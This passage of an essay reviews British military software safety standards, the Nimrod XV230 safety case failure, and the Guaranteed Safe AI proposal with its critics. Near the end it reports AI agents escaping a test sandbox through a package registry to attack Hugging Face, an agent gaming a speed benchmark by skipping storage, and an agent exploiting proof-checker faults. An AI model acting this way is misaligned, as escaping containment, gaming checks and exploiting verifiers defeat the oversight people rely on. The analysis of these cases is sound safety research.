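That reviewer would have had little official help. Jolliffe reports that the software guidance expected from 00-56 "proved elusive" despite several attempts to supply it. Both the ministry's own staff and its suppliers were struggling. Menon and colleagues mention that the ministry's project team for the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter had difficulty judging the safety of the engine control software and the cockpit displays.

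The York guidance appeared in August 2009, more than four years after the ministry withdrew 00-55. It covered how managers should assess an argument and what the argument should contain. It left out explicit guidance for software developers on the grounds that this would conflict with the goal-based approach. The omission was consistent, but programmers still had no official advice on which methods would probably be good enough.

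According to Jolliffe, the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. He gives no figures, and we can't tell why people downloaded it. Some may have been students and others working on old contracts, which DE&S allowed to continue under earlier issues. Still, we would expect frequent downloads if engineers wanted more specific instructions than 00-56 gave them. Jolliffe cites the downloads and the ministry's need for "clarity and consistency" in buying software as reasons for bringing the standard back.

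The Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's regulator for military aircraft, welcomed the result. In *MAA/Def Stan 00-970 NPA/2015-002* (2015), a notice proposing changes to its design rules, it said that the re-issued 00-55 and the latest 00-56 together "now provides a clear requirement" for safety-related programmable equipment. It had needed to wait for that text before updating its own.

### What the re-issued standard requires

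The new 00-55, which covers programmable hardware as well as software, sets five objectives. The supplier has to define safety requirements for the software's part in each hazard, and preserve them as it breaks the design into smaller pieces. It has to demonstrate that the software meets them, and deal with unintended behaviour that emerges along the way. Its confidence that it has done these things has to match the software's contribution to the risk. The first three objectives closely resemble the York guidance.

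The main addition is a default way of complying. A supplier is expected to adopt an established open standard that meets the objectives. The DE&S bulletin gives IEC 61508 and two civil aviation standards, DO-178 and DO-254, as examples. If a civil standard does not cover all the demands of military use, the supplier has to add to it. Such additions could be needed for a pump that medics might use in a moving helicopter.

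Neither the scope nor the objectives of the new 00-55 require formal methods. Any call for them comes from the civil standard the supplier adopts, and IEC 61508 recommends them at SIL 4 but does not require them. In 1997 a SIL 4 supplier had to produce a formal specification. A supplier today can follow IEC 61508 without one, but has to propose and justify any alternative to established practice. A company that wanted to replace most of its conventional testing with proof would therefore have to justify more than a company that wanted to use no proof.

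The Ministry of Defence intends the current standard to apply to every kind of technology, but notes that it probably never can. Where the standard does not cover a technology, the supplier has to devise its own way of meeting the objectives and get the project's safety committee to agree. A trained neural network could easily fall under this clause. The ministry has gone back to recommending something like a set method for familiar software, but it still relies on an argument, and on people who can judge it, when the software is unfamiliar.

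The companion standard, 00-56, has moved in the same direction. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence issued guidance on it that includes a generic table for adapting the standard's clauses to a project, and annexes on adopting IEC 61508 and an American military standard.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

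The aircraft had a safety case. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and that Haddon-Cave put its cost at more than £400,000.

The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained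 open.

The ministry's Nimrod team then had to deal with the open hazards. It graded H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the chance of such an explosion had been rated "improbable" and should have been rated higher, which would have led to further action. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

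The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its base in Scotland had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave thought nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

#### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but bring them in-house, shorten them, give front-line crews and maintainers a major role in writing them, and rename them "Risk Cases". He thought that a document meant to show that a system is safe encourages its authors to assume that it is. He therefore wanted to replace the definition in 00-56 with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

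In a later speech on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. One outcome was the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S says the ministry set up to regulate military flying independently. But the authority's manual still uses the name "safety case" and defines it in nearly the same words that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

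#### How far Nimrod counts against goal-based rules

The goal-based 00-56 cannot have caused this failure. Separate regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and BAE Systems had handed over its work before Issue 3 came out. The fatal hazard also did not involve software, so the old 00-55 would not have helped.

Nimrod matters because the failure was in the kind of document that Issue 3 made central. The ministry was also poorly placed to judge such documents. Haddon-Cave describes years of reorganisation and cuts after 1998, including a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years. He criticised the Nimrod team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer". The ministry therefore adopted a rule that depended on expert buyers while it was cutting the organisation that employed them.

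A prescriptive rule might have worked better here. The Nimrod team's leader called it a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. If a rule had forbidden that arrangement on aircraft already in service, an inspector who knew little about safety arguments could have found the problem.

### Was the method or the practice at fault?

Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one and nobody reviewed it properly. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, takes this view and calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommends a list of common traps by Tim Kelly of York. One is an imbalance of skills, where an organisation has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge it.

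This reply has considerable merit. No method works if the adviser does not read the reports, and proof would have had the same problem, since the SHOLIS customer reviewed none of Praxis's proofs. But a program can recheck a machine-checked proof even if nobody has read it, whereas a written argument needs a competent person to check it.

The reply is weaker as an account of the whole system. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases generally, including excessive length, outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and audits of process rather than substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had reported several of the same problems years earlier. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. When the same bad practice appears in two industries under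 different regulators, a rule-maker should expect it to happen again.

The problem persisted after the reforms. The Military Aviation Authority reports in its manual that too many safety cases were still stores of evidence with no argument linking it to the claim. Its audits found that developing a robust case was "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood", especially for new equipment. The authority may look harder for such faults than its predecessors did, since it exists largely because of Nimrod, but it was reporting on its own sector years after the review and had no reason to make its record look worse.

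Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, blames the method itself. Her first objection, in a mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She adds that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that other researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. If so, training authors better will not be enough, and someone who doesn't gain from the system's approval should look for contrary evidence.

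Leveson's argument from accident rates is less convincing. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she wrote that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in a review of the same title. The comparison is a poor test of safety cases anyway, because dangerous industries are the most likely to adopt them. Britain introduced them offshore in 1992 in response to the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

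The Office for Nuclear Regulation has taken the criticism seriously but kept the method. Its guide for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps from the Nimrod review. Giving inspectors this list makes sense because a supplier's own staff have less reason to look for faults.

### Choosing between methods and goals

Nobody has shown that either kind of rule produces safer systems. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether empirical evidence favoured one over the other and reached no definitive conclusion. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although they are York researchers who work on the method. They add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, and that safety cases should be judged against the alternatives. A direct test would mean developing the same expensive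 system twice under different rules, which no company is likely to pay for.

The British history suggests that a prescriptive rule is easier to enforce, because a buyer with modest expertise can see that a required item is missing. But such a rule also excludes other kinds of good evidence and goes out of date. A goal-based rule avoids both problems but transfers much of the work to whoever has to judge the argument. The ministry seems to have underestimated that work in 2004. Hamilton pointed out the following year that buyers as well as suppliers would need new skills.

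The re-issued 00-55 is a sensible compromise. It sets general objectives and a default method, and it allows justified alternatives. Similarly, a Ministry of Defence safety standard cites official advice that, where the risks are low enough, following current codes and good practice can be enough to show that a supplier has done what is reasonably practicable. But a rule can only include a default method that already exists. The ministry could rely on IEC 61508 and DO-178 because civil industries had spent years developing and using them.

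Stable conditions help too. The Military Aviation Authority's manual explains that airlines, manufacturers and maintenance companies can each argue for the safety of their own part because commercial flying has a clearly defined and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so their operators need a single argument that covers all the parts together.

Goal-based standards are most attractive for new technology, because nobody knows which methods to prescribe, but that is also where safety arguments are hardest to judge. Menon and colleagues advise reviewers to compare a safety argument with those for similar projects, and the first system of its kind has no similar projects. A regulator that asks for safety arguments about such a system needs to hire or train reviewers before the first submissions arrive, and to give them the authority to reject submissions.

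## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal, the objections and the replies

The current proposal to demand proof of AI systems comes mainly from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 17 researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They gave a common name and framework to ideas that several of them had been developing separately. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. ARIA, a British public research funder, now pays for work on guaranteed safe AI.

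### World model, specification and verifier

Besides the AI, the framework has three components: the world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a certificate that outsiders can inspect.

Suppose a neural network chooses the hourly dose on the medicine pump, and the dose limiter holds each dose to 50 milligrams. The hospital also wants the amount of drug in the patient's body never to exceed 500 milligrams. The proof of the limiter doesn't guarantee this, because permitted doses can add up. The developer also needs a world model, such as the assumption that every patient clears at least 10% of the drug each hour.

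The proof is short. Let *a* be the amount in the body, in milligrams, just after a dose. An hour later at most 0.9*a* remains, and the next dose adds at most 50. If *a* is at most 500, the new amount is at most 450 + 50 = 500. The first dose leaves at most 50 in the body, so the total never exceeds 500, however long the treatment lasts and whatever the network outputs.

This model gives a range of clearance rates meant to include every patient, rather than an exact rate for each, and the proof covers the whole range. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be conservative in this way wherever they can. But a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 5% an hour could build up nearly 1,000 milligrams, and the certificate would still be valid because the model's range doesn't include that rate.

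In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule for choosing an action from everything it has observed so far. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can leave some matters open, such as the clearance rate. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, for example the probability that the amount stays within the limit for a day. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the score falls in a permitted range, such as 0.999999 or higher.

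"Guaranteed" can therefore mean a proof that harm is impossible, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or perhaps an estimate that would reach the right limit given unlimited computing time. The estimate is much weaker, since every developer has to stop computing at some point.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each scale.

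| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; the training data contains hidden assumptions | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
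| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attempts to cause failures, guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Level 8 is testing with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 is a sound limit on the probability of failure, and it includes formal proof. The paper considers level 9 enough for proofs because people need to understand only the program that checks them, which can be a few hundred lines long. The scale does not include the rigorous arguments that 00-55 accepted in 1991.

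A higher level does not always mean a more useful guarantee. The claim that the dose limiter never sends the motor a number above 50 reaches level 5 for its world model because it holds for any patient. The claim about 500 milligrams in the body matters more to the patient, but it reaches only about level 3, and only if doctors have audited the clearance rate. A regulator that set a minimum level for each component might encourage developers to prove less important claims.

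### What each paper asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to demonstrate safety once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, as is required for aircraft and nuclear plants. Society could set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size, and a regulator could challenge the assumptions behind a developer's figures. Although the paper is about proof, the rule it suggests is goal-based, with a numerical target that developers could show they meet using empirical evidence, theoretical evidence or both. This is closer to the current 00-56 than to the 1991 mandate, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that only methods with an explicit world model will satisfy the rule for the most capable systems.

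A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had proposed a much more prescriptive scheme in *Provably safe systems*. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that their hardware runs only code carrying a proof of compliance with agreed safety standards. DNA synthesis machines and drones, for example, would not operate without proofs of safety. The requirement would apply first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

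Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, except that hardware would do the enforcing. The comparison doesn't support a demand for proof, because the agency relies on statistical evidence from clinical trials, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro consider evidence short of proof inadequate against a hostile AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms and then turn them into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. They don't expect the large neural networks themselves to be verified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research directions. It illustrates the approach's limits with the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the way she recognises her mother's face.

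#### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They start from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a capable and hostile AI would find and use it.

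This reasoning works for a completely described machine, but the proof may be too long to find. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a machine with *n* bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, which at 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A developer without a proof therefore can't tell whether the machine is unsafe or the proof is just too long to find.

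A proof about the world outside the machine takes somebody's description of that world as its axioms, and it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that only a proof covers every case a description allows, which is especially valuable when an opponent is searching for the cases that testers missed. But it doesn't show that every system without a proof is unsafe, or that having a proof makes a system safe.

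### When the world model is wrong

A calculation shows how much can depend on the world model. The figures here are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million per day if the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and that harm then has a 10% chance of happening on a given day. The overall risk for the day is:

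- Model right: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- Model wrong: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Total: about 0.001, or one in a thousand

The second term is about a thousand times larger than the first, so it is the one a regulator should worry about. Work on the proof makes almost no difference to the total:

| Change | Risk per day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| A better proof shows that harm is impossible if the model is right | 1 in 1,000 |
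| More research halves the chance that the model omits something | 1 in 2,000 |
| A separate backup prevents nine out of ten of the harms | 1 in 10,000 |

A verifier can't supply the 1%, because it only checks what follows from the model. People have to estimate the figure by comparing the model with the world, and their estimate will usually be rough. For the pump, a regulator would learn more by asking how the developer knows that every patient clears 10% an hour than by rechecking the arithmetic.

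The omission would probably also affect every copy of the product. If a thousand patients use pumps based on the same model, there is a 99% chance that almost nobody is harmed that day and a 1% chance that about a hundred people are. The average of one patient a day does not show that such a disaster is possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model error in a footnote. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proved policy meets its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million, the assurance for a whole day falls to about 92%. To keep the daily risk of failure at one in a million, ε would have to be about one in 86 billion. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every modelling error leads to harm, but it shows why they suggest approving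 systems for limited periods.

They also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup take over if it is. Sizewell B's secondary protection system played a similar role. In the calculation, the backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the same mistaken model. A backup for the pump that also assumed 10% clearance would add very little protection.

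### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's 17 authors, answers its main criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The paper quotes Andrew Dickson, who objects that engineers have no comparable proofs about physical outcomes. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He concludes that we shouldn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines or strong guarantees that drones will never hurt anyone.

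SHOLIS supports him, since its proofs covered the comparison with the wind limit but not the behaviour of the sensors.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, just as the pump's model can be right without predicting any patient's clearance rate. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was hard to model, but adding three springs to the simulation made it good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how far the simulation could be wrong, so the robot shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a safety guarantee.

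#### The DNA synthesis machine

DNA synthesis is a harder case. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) thought in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a shortcut for viruses. Scientists could compare each protein a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. This test is conservative, so it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

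She accepts that the full scheme is too hard at present. The shortcut also covers only infection, whereas the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for DNA synthesis covers toxic chemicals too.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a much easier task. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to provably refuse all others. Engineers could plausibly prove that, given secure hardware. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, just as clinicians had to choose the pump's limit of 50 milligrams. This guarantee is more modest than the one envisaged in the 2023 paper, that biological designs would themselves be provably safe for humans.

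Dickson also asks how buyers can know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, provided nobody has tampered with the hardware. But Tegmark and Omohundro list provably detecting tampering among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Dickson is right about ambitious claims, such as that a drone can never hurt anyone. His objection is weaker against a claim about one physical quantity in a controlled setting, where engineers can measure its range and add a margin.

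### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, wants formal verification to be one method among several. He objects that guaranteed safe AI doesn't remove the problem and "you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time listing specific threats and explaining why each one is or isn't a concern.

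He also considers verification tools far from able to handle the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the framework doesn't require proofs about the weights. The verifier can check what the AI proposes to do, as the limiter checks the dose, without knowing how the network arrived at it.

She, like Dalrymple and colleagues, answers the main objection by arguing that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, though a limited one. The SHOLIS proofs likewise made assumptions about the device drivers explicit. Moving a problem into stated assumptions is progress if people can inspect it more easily there, as a doctor can check a stated clearance rate.

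Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict their effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because a hostile AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's predictions might also take a form that no human could audit.

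#### The rejoinder

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea that anyone could produce useful conservative models "risible" and the whole programme "vaporware". He asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper.

He also noticed a tension in the case for the framework. Its advocates say it is important because near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, but when they discuss feasibility, they restrict it to closed and well-understood settings, which excludes ordinary language. He added that different people often make the two arguments, but a legislator who hears both could still easily conclude that proof is available for the systems that cause the most concern.

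His comment on monitoring is weaker. He thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. In the illustrative calculation, the guarantee is genuine but nearly all the risk remains, so monitoring is still useful. He does have a point about the word "guaranteed", which most people would take to mean that no such risk exists.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would keep to verified software where machine learning does the job better. He expects some tasks will always need learned systems, and that someone will have to manage the risks of those systems.

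### What no fixed verifier can certify

Several papers from 2026 argue that verification has theoretical limits. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper with a set of rules. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe.

A program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. A programmer can do the same with any computation, by writing a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that runs forever, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out any general method for doing that.

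Violations are easier to confirm, since anyone can watch the safe open. For a rule such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", nobody can reliably confirm either compliance or violation, because an unanswered customer might still get an answer tomorrow. A time limit makes every rule checkable in principle, but for some programs, a checker that is always right would take about as long as running the program.

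*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this reasoning to systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change. Its results still allow a fixed system to be certified at one moment, but the certificate would cover only that version, so a law would have to treat a self-modified system as a new one. The C-130J's mission computer raised a smaller form of this problem when a new software release needed new proofs.

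*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims more than its theorem supports. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that, beyond some level of complexity, a fixed proof system cannot prove that a record both complies with a policy and is that complex. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex records that comply. But the difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. If the policy is that no dose exceeds 50 milligrams, a simple program can check the dose in any record, however complex the rest of the record is.

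#### The reply

Kang and Kim point out that these theorems concern a single procedure that must handle every program. The theorems don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, just as the lack of a general method for proving theorems doesn't stop mathematicians from proving particular ones. The pump proof covers an unlimited number of hours in a few lines, because it shows that the total starts at or below 500 milligrams and that no single hour can push it above that limit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly rejects a general procedure for open-ended use but allows for verification of restricted systems.

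A gatekeeper can therefore refuse any program without a proof. It will reject some safe programs, but it won't admit an unsafe one if its rules and model are right. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of *n* bits must fail to approve some compliant program of about *n* bits. He also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper rather than from typical ones. Refusing the Goldbach program therefore seems reasonable.

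The theorems support putting the burden of proof on the developer, because a regulator can finish checking a developer's proof but cannot decide, for every program submitted, whether it is safe. Kang and Kim also advise developers to design a system so that it has a proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later, which was expensive for Sizewell B's owners.

### When a proof protects anyone

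A developer may have a valid proof and still have an unsafe system. Kang and Kim give four conditions for a proof to protect the people who rely on it.

- **The verifier accepts only real proofs.** In 2026 the developers of Lean fixed several faults in its core checker. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a false statement.
- **The underlying logic is consistent.** Otherwise it can prove anything.
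- **The definitions mean what people think they mean.** A proof of "no escape" is only as good as the formula that stands for an escape.
- **The model matches the system in use.** Otherwise the model may be safe and the real system unsafe.

A regulator's own checker helps with the first condition. The second is common to all mathematics done in a given logic, so nobody needs to re-examine it for each product. The last two need people who know the application, and the match with the real system must be checked for each deployment.

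Kang and Kim's main example is the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment was connected to a registry of software packages. The testers treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the testers' understanding of the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

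*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the definitions were also at fault. An AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data, but nobody had written down that the program must store the data it is given. The values in the test followed a pattern, so the agent made the program about six times faster by having it regenerate them on request instead of storing anything.

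This example suggests that the 10% chance of harm in the illustrative calculation may be too low. That figure treats the model's omission as something the system might come across by chance. An AI that searches hard for plans the verifier will accept may favour plans that exploit the omission, because they can score well without doing what people wanted. If the chance of harm rises from 10% to 90%, the overall risk rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in a hundred, even though the proof is unchanged. A regulator should therefore rely less on the lower figure as AI becomes more capable.

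One response is to give the AI fewer ways to affect the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses the example of an agent that makes payments. A proof that the recorded payment was within budget does not rule out other fees added by the seller. But if the agent is isolated and can act only through a few approved tools, developers can study what each tool does and reuse the results for every agent under the same conditions.

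### Bounded and open-ended uses

Some of these objections apply to every use of proof, while others matter only when the task is open-ended. The table compares a pump's dose limiter with a general-purpose chatbot.

| Objection | Dose limiter | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The checker may have a fault | Applies | Applies equally |
| The model may not match the real system | Applies, but engineers can list and test most of the assumptions | Applies, and nobody can list the assumptions |
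| The specification may miss what people want | Applies, but experts can review a few lines | Applies, and nobody has an adequate specification |
| Safety depends on modelling human behaviour | Hardly applies to the limit itself | Applies to almost every answer |
| No verifier can certify every safe system | Doesn't matter, because the developer has one small program to prove | Matters if the system keeps changing itself or can run any program |

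Krentsel and colleagues also use an example that is even simpler than the limiter, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people only want the correct sum under fixed rules of logic, engineers can show that both the specification and the model are complete. They can't do so if someone also cares about the circuit's timing or how it behaves when hot. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing setting, developers can narrow the gaps in the specification and model but can't certify that they have closed them.

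The framework's supporters see roughly the same limits. Ammann thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other settings that scientists understand well. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because people can use language in too many ways for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalise a rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, when the harm depends on countless facts about the recipient. They say simpler tasks could come first, such as ensuring that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

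Proofs about bounded parts can still reduce the danger from an open-ended AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) prioritises formal verification of security properties on the grounds that securing even the parts people can define leaves an AI agent far fewer weaknesses to exploit. A proved barrier between an agent and the internet would hold regardless of the agent's reasoning, as long as the model of the barrier included every way out. It would not stop the agent from giving bad advice through a permitted channel.

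A law requiring proof for every powerful AI system would therefore have to keep general-purpose chatbots off the market or accept another kind of evidence for them. If it required proof only for defined parts, such as access controls and limits on physical devices, developers could begin with properties that engineers already know how to write down.

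## Trained neural networks: what has been proved about them

Software tools can prove useful properties of small trained networks, such as one that controls a car's brakes. For large language models, the proofs so far cover single layers or the replies to single prompts.

Engineers who followed 00-55 wrote a specification and then showed that each part of the program did what the specification required of it. In SHOLIS, for example, the procedure that set the alarm had an annotation giving its purpose. A neural network, by contrast, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes on the total. In the most common design, it passes on zero if the total is negative. Training sets the parameters without giving any of them a purpose, so an analyst has no specification to check a single neuron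 against.

The network as a whole is still a mathematical function, and in some ways it is convenient to analyse, because most designs have no loops, pointers or interrupts. But they depend on floating-point arithmetic, which the 1989 draft of 00-55 would have banned. An analyst can prove statements about how the outputs depend on the inputs, if somebody can write them down.

### Writing down what a braking system must do

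Suppose a car's emergency braking system has one camera. A perception network uses each image to estimate the distance to an obstacle, and a control network uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes.

The car must stop before its distance *d* from an obstacle reaches zero. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a simple model for checking this when the obstacle is stationary. Every 0.05 seconds, *d* falls by 0.05*v* and the speed *v* falls by 0.05*a*, where *a* is the deceleration.

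The requirement for the perception network is much harder to state. "Recognises every pedestrian" would need a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out the ones with pedestrians, so developers train a network on examples instead.

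Engineers can partly avoid the problem by working out how accurate the perception has to be for the car to meet its requirement. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can decelerate at 7.9 metres per second squared needs just under 26 metres to stop. If the control network brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 30 metres, and the car covers up to a metre between readings, the estimate can safely be up to 3 metres too high. That limit is a precise requirement, and it doesn't mention pedestrians. But to prove that the system meets it, engineers still have to describe every image the camera might produce at each distance.

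### Bounding the outputs and splitting the inputs

A tester runs a network on one input at a time. A verifier takes a whole range of inputs and calculates limits on the outputs. A network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons is enough to show the method:

- *p* equals *x* if *x* is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- *q* equals −*x* if *x* is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is *p* + *q*.

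Suppose the developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron gives a number between 0 and 1, so adding the limits shows only that the output is at most 2. This limit is too loose because *p* and *q* are never both positive. The verifier can split the range of *x* at zero. When *x* is zero or more, *q* is 0, and when *x* is zero or less, *p* is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases and the property holds for every input.

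Researchers call this branch and bound. A tool keeps splitting until it has proved every piece, found an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. The best tools use tighter limits than these, so they need fewer splits. In the worst case the work still grows very quickly with the number of neurons, because each can be on or off, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Memory is another constraint. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard tools need the network's parameters and the coefficients of the limits to fit on one graphics processor (GPU), and adapts ways of spreading them over several.

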